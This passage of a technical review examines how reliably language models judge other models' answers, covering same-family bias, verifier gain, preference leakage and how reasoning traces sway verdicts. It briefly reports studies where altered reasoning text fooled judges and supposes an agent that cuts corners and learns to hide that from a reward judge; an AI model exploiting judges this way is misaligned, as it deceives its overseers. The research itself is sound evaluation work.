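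On open-ended prompts, which have no single correct answer, judges also show some preference for their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 models judge pairs of answers from the four families, and no judge saw its own output. They measured the preference by comparing how much support the same answers received from the judge in their own family and from the other three judges. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% and 42.1%, a same-family advantage of 7.6 points for both. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and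 Yi the worst.

Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the answers didn't reduce the same-family advantage. Familiar wording may explain much of it, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per token to that judge. Adjusting for predictability reduced the advantage by 61%, although this association doesn't establish the cause.

### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how much a developer would gain from a different judge, which similarity scores don't show. Its measure, *verifier gain*, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy. In the hypothetical example below, a generator answers 100 problems and gets 60 right, and two judges check its answers.

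| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 60 | 57 | 45 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts | 77% | 77% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 74% | 85% |
| Verifier gain | 14 points | 25 points |

The judges are equally accurate, but B is much more useful because it accepts fewer wrong answers. However, B also rejects a quarter of the correct answers, so the generator needs about 1.9 attempts for each accepted answer instead of 1.3. A judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

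Verifier gain gives the exact improvement if the developer discards rejected answers, but it can greatly overstate the improvement if the generator keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer. Suppose a generator always solves half of its problems and almost never solves the rest, and the judge accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in ten. The verifier gain is 41 points. But with unlimited attempts, almost every hard problem ends with a wrong answer that the judge accepted, so the real improvement is close to zero. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairs of generator and judge with up to ten attempts per problem, and found that pairs with a higher verifier gain did improve more. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing pairs than for predicting the exact improvement.

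### Checking oneself, a relative or an outsider

Lu and colleagues applied this measure to 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used nine benchmarks covering Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, common sense, science and general knowledge. Each judge received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned step by step and returned a verdict. The main comparison used 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

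The gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked other models in their family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges overall, but they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families. Judges also accepted more of a model's wrong answers when its solutions were more similar to their own, whether or not the two models belonged to the same family.

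Training models to reason widened the difference. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after post-training, which raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 35.4% on average. The trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, but they became much better at checking answers from other model families.

The researchers' explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors that remain after this checking are ones the model missed, so a second check by the same model finds little. The judge hasn't already checked another family's solutions, so its improved reasoning can help it find errors in them. This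 explanation fits the results well, but the evidence is a count of phrases, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

Part of the pattern would appear even if judges treated every generator alike. A generator that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from any judge. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong generator, while most of the other models it checks are weaker and have more room to improve. A strong model's remaining errors may also be hard for any judge to spot. Separating these effects requires showing every judge the same set of wrong answers.

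Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested whether models are more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. Six small vision-language models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six, in a new conversation and without being told which model wrote them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, all six judges were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. At those ratios, a judge that would accept 60% of comparable errors by other models would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

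In a further test, the researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the model that had given it to answer the question again. The model gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. So these judges accepted their own errors largely because they would make them again, and hiding the answer would have helped little. The experiment supports Lu and colleagues' view that a model is at a disadvantage when checking its own answers, but it compares each model with all the others, so it doesn't show how much better a judge from a different family is than one from the same family.

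Gains are largest on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, these were Sudoku, logic puzzles and the two mathematics benchmarks. A Sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check the solution by reading the rows, columns and boxes. Gains were smaller on general knowledge, common sense and specialised science, where the judge needs to know the same facts as the generator. Matrix multiplication also gained less, probably because a judge tends to check a product by calculating it again. The Django patch belongs partly in each group. A reviewer can run the code to see what it does, but it has to know about `1 == True` to think of trying the integer 1.

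### Fixed claims give a smaller benefit

Gorbett and colleagues were much less favourable about using a model from another family. They based their comparison on their probes' verdicts on ready-made claims, and built the probes in two ways. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between a model's average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits the boundary that best separates the two sets of activations.

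| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both types of probe, models from different families made less correlated errors than models from the same family, but their false agreement was less than a percentage point lower with one probe and no lower with the other. This is mainly because about half of all false agreement is the overlap expected from the two models' error rates alone, which a change of family doesn't reduce. Two of the five families also contributed only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made the cross-family pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement was 8.4% both within and across families for logistic probes, and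 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them for mass-mean probes. Among models of similar size, even the difference in correlation was no longer statistically significant.

False agreement varied far more across individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer who picks a judge by family alone therefore ignores most of what determines how many errors the two models share.

This study and that of Lu and colleagues measure different things, although their results seem to conflict. Gorbett and colleagues counted false agreements as a share of all false claims, whereas the only errors a judge of generated work sees are the generator's. With mass-mean probes, and excluding the two families that had only one model, each model accepted about 21% of false claims. Of the false claims that one model accepted, a model from the same family therefore accepted roughly 46% and a model from another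 family 43%. Measured this way, the benefit of using a different family looks larger, but it is still only about three percentage points.

The more important difference is that a wrong solution comes from the generator's own reasoning, which a similar judge may repeat, while a ready-made false claim doesn't come from either model's reasoning. The probes also measured verdicts that the models gave without reasoning, while the judges in the study by Lu and colleagues reasoned before they answered. Gorbett and colleagues didn't test judgements of generated work.

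The two studies also use different baselines. Much of the benefit that Lu and colleagues report comes from replacing a model that checks itself. Gorbett and colleagues didn't test self-checking, since even their same-family pairs consisted of two different models. There is strong evidence against using the generator as its own judge, but the evidence for preferring a judge from another family to a different model from the same family is weaker and depends on the task.

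*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) adds some evidence from larger models, but its comparison is less controlled. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced several candidate answers to each problem, and the researchers selected among them either with DeepSeek-V3.2 or by agreement with models from other families. Selecting by agreement worked better on all seven benchmarks, but part of the advantage may come from using several models instead of one.

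### Adding an outside reviewer

Developers can use both kinds of judge. Song tested this with the 30 Korean documents, scripts and pieces of code in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted 150 errors. Claude reviewed them in new sessions, as did GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper, lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%). Two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%), which is 14 points fewer (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). But the single GPT-5.4 review also found 64 on its own, so the mixed pair should be compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews as well. On the 29 items for which all the necessary reviews succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That difference of 4.1 points could easily be chance (interval −2.1 to 10.3), so most of the improvement over two Claude reviews may have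 come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

Claude and GPT-5.4 found somewhat different errors. When Claude wrote two reviews, 52% of the errors it found appeared in both. This overlap was 59% for two GPT-5.4 reviews and 46% for one review from each model. However, two reviewers with the same detection rates who missed errors independently would have found about 96 errors between them. Claude and GPT-5.4 found 11 fewer, probably because some errors were hard for both.

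Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight reviewer, did no better than a single review by Claude in either the old session or a new one. Its F1 score was 24.0% when it saw the original request and 27.0% when it didn't. Even GPT-5.4's best score, 32.3%, was not significantly above Claude's 28.6% in a new session.

The averages don't show how the results differed by type of work. On technical documents, every outside condition scored between 30% and 42%, while Claude scored between 17% and 25% under all its conditions. On code, Claude in a new session scored 40.7%, higher than any outside reviewer. Song suggests that a model understands its own programming patterns better, but he didn't test this. He also reports no confidence intervals for these scores.

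Outside reviewers also have their own gaps in knowledge. By an automatic keyword count, about 9% of their false alarms came from these gaps, mostly claims that some feature or tool didn't exist. A reviewer trained before a software library's latest release could reject correct code that uses the new version.

Because the errors were planted, these results can't show whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes. Claude also found 56 errors in the first run, which the main comparison uses, but 37 and 29 in the next two. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. Mixed pairs seem to have a fairly consistent advantage, though the Korean keyword matching may have undercounted the errors found in Claude's many English reviews.

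### A different brand with the same lineage

A judge and a generator from different developers may still derive from the same model. Perplexity's Decider, for example, is a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B, so it would be a questionable outside check on a Qwen model. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model on the output of its own R1, so the model is related to both. The DeepSeek models that Lu and colleagues tested were so small that they must also have been distilled versions built on Qwen or Llama. Lu and colleagues also counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families. Some of their cross-family pairs were therefore related, which may have made the advantage of judges from other families look smaller than it is.

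Training data can connect two models even when neither was built from the other's weights. Many developers train on *synthetic data*, text that another model wrote, and a model trained this way can pick up its teacher's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours students trained on its own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another.

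The preference leakage score measures how much more each judge favours its own student than the other judge does. Suppose GPT-4o awards its student 60% of the wins, and Gemini awards that same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess across the two students.

For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral and 27.9% with Qwen. For students of Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both Mistral and Qwen. The score depends only on differences between two judges, so it would also be zero if both had the same bias, and a score near zero doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges.

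Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same developer and similar generation, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
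| Same developer but an older series, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

In the second row, the student is a Mistral model that learned from another Mistral model and never saw GPT-4o's answers directly. The judges still favoured it almost as much as one that had. In the last row, the judge and the writer come from the same developer, and there is little leakage. Whether the judge and the writer share a developer is therefore a poor guide to leakage.

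Leakage also increased with the share of synthetic data in the training set, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Leakage was much lower, at 5.2%, when the students learned from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers instead of copying its answers.

The judges seem to respond mainly to style. They couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Leakage was also lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems. Preference leakage is therefore more of a threat to leaderboards and grades for writing than to a check on whether a patch works. A student probably also learns some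 of its teacher's factual mistakes, which would matter for such a check, but this experiment didn't measure this.

Most developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders usually can't trace these connections. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or families may overstate how diverse a set of models is, and recommends estimating the models' relationships from their behavior. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, estimated these relationships for nine models by comparing their responses to the same five prompts. By this measure, Qwen and GPT models were as close to each other as models within one family, while Kimi-K2.5 was the furthest from all the others. The distances are rough because the comparison used so few prompts.

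The most distant model was not the best judge in one set of experiments. Qwen2.5-72B answered factual questions whose prompts said that experts recommended a particular wrong option, and a second model reviewed its reasoning and gave a final answer. Alone, Qwen was right 66.5% of the time and Kimi-K2.5 82.0%. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when Kimi-K2.5 reviewed Qwen's reasoning but rose to 82.8% when GPT-4o did. Neither a model's distance from the generator nor its own accuracy predicted how well it would correct the generator's mistakes. Kimi-K2.5 resisted the same misleading prompts much better when it hadn't seen Qwen's reasoning, so reading that reasoning before answering may be why it did badly as a reviewer.

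## Measuring how visible reasoning changes a verdict

We can test whether a generator's reasoning misleads a judge, as it may have misled Kimi-K2.5, by comparing the judge's verdicts on the same answers with and without the reasoning trace. *Reasoning contamination* means the errors a judge makes because it saw the trace. A trace may also correct some of the judge's errors, so the test has to count both the errors it causes and the errors it corrects.

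### The paired experiment

The experiment needs questions with known reference answers. A generator answers each question q, and the researcher saves its answer a and its reasoning trace r. In one new conversation, the judge sees only q and a, and accepts or rejects a. In another, it also sees r. The judge never sees the reference answer, which the researcher uses afterwards to check the verdicts. Both verdicts must be about the saved answer. If the generator answered the question again, its answer might differ, and that alone could change the verdict.

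Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, write J for the verdict, with 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The effect of the trace on one verdict is then:

ΔJ = J(q, a, r) − J(q, a)

The change in verdict is 0 if showing the reasoning leaves the verdict the same, +1 if it turns a rejection into an acceptance, and −1 if it turns an acceptance into a rejection. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether the answer was right.

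| | ΔJ = +1 (now accepted) | ΔJ = −1 (now rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | A new false acceptance | One false acceptance fewer |
| Right answer | One false rejection fewer | A new false rejection |

Suppose a judge rejects the faulty Django patch when it sees only the issue and the patch. The judge then reads the agent's argument that only True and False can get past the guard, and accepts the patch. Here ΔJ = +1 and the patch is wrong, so the trace caused a false acceptance.

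### Why the pass rate and accuracy mislead

Let W⁺ and W⁻ be the numbers of wrong answers with ΔJ = +1 and ΔJ = −1, and let R⁺ and R⁻ be the same counts for right answers. If there are N answers, of which W are wrong and R are right, the trace changes the usual measures as follows:

- pass rate: (W⁺ + R⁺ − W⁻ − R⁻) / N
- accuracy: (R⁺ + W⁻ − W⁺ − R⁻) / N
- false acceptance rate: (W⁺ − W⁻) / W
- false rejection rate: (R⁻ − R⁺) / R

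The pass rate rises by the same amount whether the judge accepts one more right answer or one more wrong one. Accuracy distinguishes between them but gives every answer the same weight, so when nearly all the answers are right, a judge can raise its accuracy by accepting everything.

Tu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge its own answers to 500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, 470 of which it had solved. Its verdicts were correct 75.2% of the time without the reasoning trace and 94.6% with it, but accepting every answer would have scored 94.0%. With the trace, it accepted 111 more of the right answers, but it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12.

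On MATH500, a set of harder competition problems, the trace's effect on the same judge's accuracy depended on the mix of right and wrong answers. On the full set, where about 85% of the answers were right, the trace raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.6%. On a subset with 70 right and 70 wrong answers, it lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

### Weak and strong judges

Tu and colleagues used four generators: DeepSeek-V3.1 and the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The ten judges were these four models, two Llama 3.1 models, two GLM-4 models from Zhipu AI, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Besides the two mathematics benchmarks, the researchers used 500 questions each from Natural Questions, which asks for single facts, and HotpotQA, which requires combining several. They classed GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude as strong judges and the other seven as weak, based on the models'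 size and how well they answered questions themselves.

On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of the 500 questions correctly, so the judges saw 116 right answers and 384 wrong ones. The study's tables give each type of error as a share of all 500 answers, so we calculate the false acceptance rate as a share of the wrong answers and the false rejection rate as a share of the right ones. Without the trace, Qwen3-8B as a judge wrongly accepted 191 answers (38.2% of the total), or 50% of the wrong ones. With the trace, it wrongly accepted 329 (65.8% of the total), or 86% of the wrong ones. Claude's false rejections rose with the trace from 2.2% to 10.2% of all answers, or from 9% to 44% of the right ones.

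| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without trace | With trace | Right answers rejected, without trace | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

All seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the trace. Qwen3-8B switched from rejecting to accepting on 170 wrong answers, while Claude did so on 3 and made the opposite, correct switch on 83. One question asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. Qwen3-8B's trace put the song on the wrong album and went on to a coherent story about a fan named Amanda Kessel, who was the wrong answer. Tu and colleagues suggest that such traces mislead weak judges because the reasoning stays internally consistent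 after an early mistake.

Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with the trace because it rejected far more answers, both right and wrong, and 77% of the answers were wrong. The increase therefore doesn't show that it got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the two had been equally common, the same error rates would have given it an accuracy of 81% without the trace and 74% with it. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 73% to 76%. GPT-4o's accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at about 79%, while its false acceptance rate fell from 21% to 16% and its false rejection rate rose from 21% to 38%.

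The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the false rejections. The researchers told the judges to answer "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, and counted "uncertain" as a rejection. A judge that was merely unsure after reading a long, hesitant trace would therefore be counted as rejecting the answer. The judges also had to answer without reasoning first. This may explain why the traces helped them accept correct answers in mathematics, since a trace contains the working that the judges were not allowed to do.

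### Reasoning that misled every judge

DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning traces misled strong judges too. The model answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions sample correctly, and six models judged its answers. When the judges saw the trace, Claude's false acceptance rate rose from 12% to 63%, GPT-4o's from 17% to 87%, and DeepSeek's own from 18% to 94%. Claude also rejected 22% of the right answers, up from 8% without the trace.

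Tu and colleagues think that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. DeepSeek's wrong answers don't seem to have been harder to spot on their own, because Claude accepted a smaller share of them than of Qwen3-8B's when it wasn't shown the reasoning. But changing the generator changed both the answers and the reasoning. The researchers could have separated the two effects by having DeepSeek write the reasoning for Qwen3-8B's wrong answers.

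Claude's exact figures also call for some caution. When shown no reasoning trace, Claude accepted 43% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions but only 12% of Qwen3-32B's, although Qwen3-32B was right more often. The study doesn't explain this, and it is hard to measure a smaller effect against a judge whose standards vary so much between runs.

The problem also affects judges that review actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) changed only the reasoning text of agents that carry out tasks on websites, keeping their actions fixed, and the judges' false acceptances rose substantially.

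### What judges respond to in a trace

To find out which features of a trace matter, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's traces, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They describe this as disrupting the trace's fluency, though "coherence" would be more exact, since each statement reads well. They then made the statements false, one after another, for example by changing 365 days to 100, which also has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

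Qwen3-8B answered 44.8% of another sample of Natural Questions correctly. As the judge, it accepted 91.0% of the answers when shown the original trace, 61.0% when the trace began with the statements and all of them were true, and 58.8% when one of them was false. For GPT-4o, the figures were 48.6%, 18.4% and 13.4%. Falsifying more of the statements had no consistent further effect. Statements at the end of the trace lowered acceptance less, and GPT-4o still accepted 39.2% of answers when all of them were true. Tu and colleagues compare this to a human reader who finds an error at the start of an argument and distrusts everything after it.

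These results show that a judge's verdict depends partly on how well the trace reads. The study reports only pass rates here, so the results don't show whether judges got better at finding wrong answers when the trace was damaged. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1.0% of answers when the true statements came first, so it must have rejected nearly all of the right ones.

Tu and colleagues also compared judging with a trace to self-judging, in which a model answers a question and rates its answer in the same response. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when self-judging. As a separate judge of the same answers, it accepted 61.7% with the trace and 53.7% without it. The corresponding rates for Qwen3-14B were 71.5%, 70.9% and 60.2%. For these two models, moving the review into a separate prompt made almost no difference to the acceptance rate if the prompt included the trace. Qwen3-32B, however, accepted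 79.5% of its answers when self-judging and around 84% to 85% as a separate judge, with or without the trace.

### More lenient or less able?

A trace could raise false acceptances by making the judge more willing to accept any answer or by making it worse at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory, a method widely used in psychology, separates the two. Let A be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and B the share of right answers that it rejects. Then:

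d′ = z(A) − z(B)

c = ½[z(A) + z(B)]

The function z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the judge discriminates better, and a higher c means it is stricter.

On Natural Questions, showing the judges the trace behind Qwen3-8B's answers moved their standards by similar amounts in opposite directions. Qwen3-8B's c fell from −0.50 to −1.39, and Claude's rose from −0.37 to 0.64. Qwen3-8B's d′ fell from 1.0 to 0.7 and Claude's from 1.9 to 1.6, but with only 116 right answers these drops could easily be chance.

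*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this analysis to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 96 wrong and 84 right answers, each with a short reasoning trace. Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and the answer, with or without the trace. On average, the trace raised their false acceptance rate from 58% to 71% and lowered their false rejection rate from 23% to 12%, while accuracy fell by less than two points. The average c fell by 0.45 and d′ barely changed, so the judges mostly became more lenient.

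The judges often reversed confident verdicts when shown a plausible explanation, accepting 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect". Knowing the answer only partly protected them. On easier questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, deliberately persuasive explanations still raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 16% to 23%. GPT-5.4 mini, which had written all the answers, accepted 82% of its wrong ones even without an explanation, more than any other judge, as we would expect from a judge that shares the generator's errors.

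Not every judge became more lenient. The explanations had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected somewhat more wrong answers when it saw the explanations, but it became more lenient on a second set of images.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), traces made judges stricter. Five judges reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. They also saw customer reviews, and whenever a recommendation was wrong, one of them revealed the problem. The researchers used templates to write the traces, which ranged from a short summary to a detailed account that claimed to have verified everything. The judges caught more than 99% of the wrong recommendations regardless of the trace. But as the traces became more detailed, Qwen3-Next-80B's false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%, while Claude Opus 4.6's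 rose from 22% to 30%.

The problem arose partly because the reviews didn't name the restaurant, so the judges couldn't check the trace's claims. When the researchers added the names, Qwen3-Next-80B's false rejection rate was lower, but it still rose from 25% to 65% as the traces grew more detailed.

The result may differ because of the evidence available to the judges. A judge that can read a damning review has less reason to rely on the trace than one that has to remember a fact or interpret a scan. The instructions may also have contributed, since the researchers warned these judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told them to verify its claims. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a trace will make a judge more lenient, and has to measure both error rates.

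### Controls for a sound test

Some of the verdicts that changed in the paired experiment would have changed anyway. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of responses ten times, with its randomness setting at zero. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.4% of the pairs, and all the disagreement came from ten pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a rate of about 14% for two judges at a higher randomness setting, with most of the disagreement on a minority of questions.

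Suppose a judge accepts an answer with probability p each time, whether or not it sees the trace. Its verdicts with and without the trace will differ with probability 2p(1−p), which is 18% if p = 0.9. In a test with 500 such answers, we expect 45 verdicts to change in each direction even though the trace had no effect. These changes cancel out on average in the false acceptance and false rejection rates, but they inflate the counts W⁺, W⁻, R⁺ and R⁻.

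After Claude saw Qwen3-8B's trace on GSM8K, it changed 14% of its verdicts from accepting a right answer to rejecting it. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude was too critical. But their table implies that about 18% of verdicts changed from rejecting a right answer to accepting it, so Claude's false rejection rate fell slightly, from 34% to 30%. Many of these changes may have been due to chance, since the judges ran with some randomness and the study doesn't report repeated verdicts.

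The remedy is to collect several verdicts on each answer in each condition and replace the single J with the share of acceptances. Comparing two batches of verdicts, both given without the trace, then shows how much change to expect from chance. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, took eight verdicts on each solution to a mathematics problem. They deliberately left some randomness in the judge. Without it, a judge that became slightly less inclined to reject a solution would usually return the same verdict as before, and the experiment would miss the change.

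A judge may also react to the presence of extra text, regardless of its content. Researchers can check for this by replacing the trace with irrelevant text of the same length. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether a judge becomes more lenient after checking and repairing a different solution earlier in the conversation, using an exchange of equal length about an unrelated task as the control. The unrelated exchange itself raised false rejections by 1.6 points in one of three models and had no clear effect in the other two. Compared with this control, the earlier check and repair lowered false rejections by 2.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the model and prompt wording.

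The choice of irrelevant text can make a large difference, as the average results of Cai and colleagues for the same 180 answers show.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 23% |
| Generic remarks about examining the image carefully | 55% | 25% |
| A trace that belongs to a different question | 26% | 54% |
| A justification written afterwards for this answer | 70% | 13% |
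| The trace written with this answer | 71% | 12% |

The generic remarks had little effect, which suggests that judges became lenient because the explanation supported the specific answer being judged. A trace from a different question is not a neutral control, because judges seem to treat the mismatch as a sign that the answer is wrong. Something similar may have happened when Tu and colleagues inserted facts about the Earth's orbit.

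Another control is to show the judge a different model's reasoning for the same answer, which tests whether the generator's own reasoning has a special effect or whether any competent argument would do. When Cai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write the justifications instead of GPT-5.4 mini, the judges' rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.4 points, compared with 12.7 points with GPT-5.4 mini's. So any competent argument seems to have been enough on these questions. The control is especially useful when the judge and generator belong to the same family. If a Qwen judge accepts Qwen's wrong answers more often with Qwen's reasoning than with Gemini's, their shared lineage is probably making the reasoning more convincing.

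The test also needs enough right and wrong answers. Qwen3-8B produced only 30 wrong answers on GSM8K, so one changed verdict on them moves the false acceptance rate by more than three percentage points. Equal numbers of right and wrong answers are a sensible default, but they don't make the two groups comparable, because wrong answers tend to come from harder questions. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore drew their 929 correct and 929 incorrect solutions from four sources, ranging from school to olympiad problems, in the same proportions for both groups.

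Finally, the instructions should stay the same across conditions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked judges to find flaws in reasoning with a missing step. The judges caught 31% of these flaws with a generic prompt and 79% with one that listed the types of error, and wrongly flagged 20% of sound reasoning with either prompt. If the prompt with the trace also lists what to look for, the experiment may measure the effect of that advice.

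### Why asking the judge is not enough

It would be much easier to show the judge the trace and ask what influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges report such influences. Six models chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. Each text carried an irrelevant label, such as a claim that it was written in 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels, so any consistent change in a judge's choices had to come from the labels.

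On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labeled 2025 instead of 1950, but it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. On creative writing, the labels moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons on factual questions and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but the labels still moved their choices by 37 and 32 points, respectively.

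A judge may also mention something that had little effect. Qwen3-235B referred to labels about the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for the factual questions, although swapping these labels changed its choices by only 3 points. A judge's explanation is therefore unreliable evidence of what influenced its verdict, whether it mentions a factor or omits it. The tests used short labels and mostly older models, so the rates may be different for reasoning traces and newer judges. Only an experiment that adds and removes the trace can show whether it changed the verdict.

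The restaurant study also suggests caution about the reasons judges give. When the reviews didn't name the restaurants, the judge complained in about 60% of the false rejections that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated this complaint, but the number of false rejections fell by only 42%, from 592 to 342. The judges evidently found a different reason to reject some of the same correct recommendations.

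Asking for a confidence score doesn't solve the problem either. In the same study, Qwen3-Next-80B's confidence scores averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. A developer who sent only the model's low-confidence verdicts to a person would have missed nearly all of the false rejections.

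## When a judge should and should not see the reasoning

Whether a judge should see the generator's reasoning depends on what its verdict is for. Suppose the agent that wrote the faulty Django patch had written in its trace, "The official tests probably won't try the integer 1, so I'll leave that case." A judge that only has to decide whether the patch works doesn't need this sentence, because it can run the guard with 1. But the judge does need it to decide whether the agent cut corners on purpose, since an honest mistake would produce the same patch. If a judge lowered the agent's reward in training because of the sentence, the agent might learn to fix the guard, or it might just learn to leave the sentence out.

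### Checking whether an answer is right

When a judge only has to decide whether an answer is right, seeing the reasoning trace hurts more often than it helps. In the experiments by Tu and by Cai, the trace led most judges to accept more wrong answers and some strong judges to reject more right ones.

Google DeepMind built its mathematics agent, Aletheia, with this hazard in mind. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes an agent in which a Generator proposes a solution, a Verifier checks it and a Reviser repairs it. This repeats until the Verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. All three parts call a Gemini base model, so the Verifier differs from the Generator mainly in what it reads.

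Feng and colleagues had noticed that a model could recognise flaws it had overlooked if they separated its final output from its thinking and added well-chosen instructions. They suggest that training may encourage a model to guess or bluff when it has to produce an answer, or that a long trace may act as misleading support for a wrong solution. A language model judges what is likely from the text in front of it, so several pages of argument can make a conclusion seem more probable even if the argument is bad. If bluffing is the problem, a separate request to check the solution might be enough, even with the trace attached, but if the trace is misleading, the developer has to remove it. The researchers didn't test which explanation is right.

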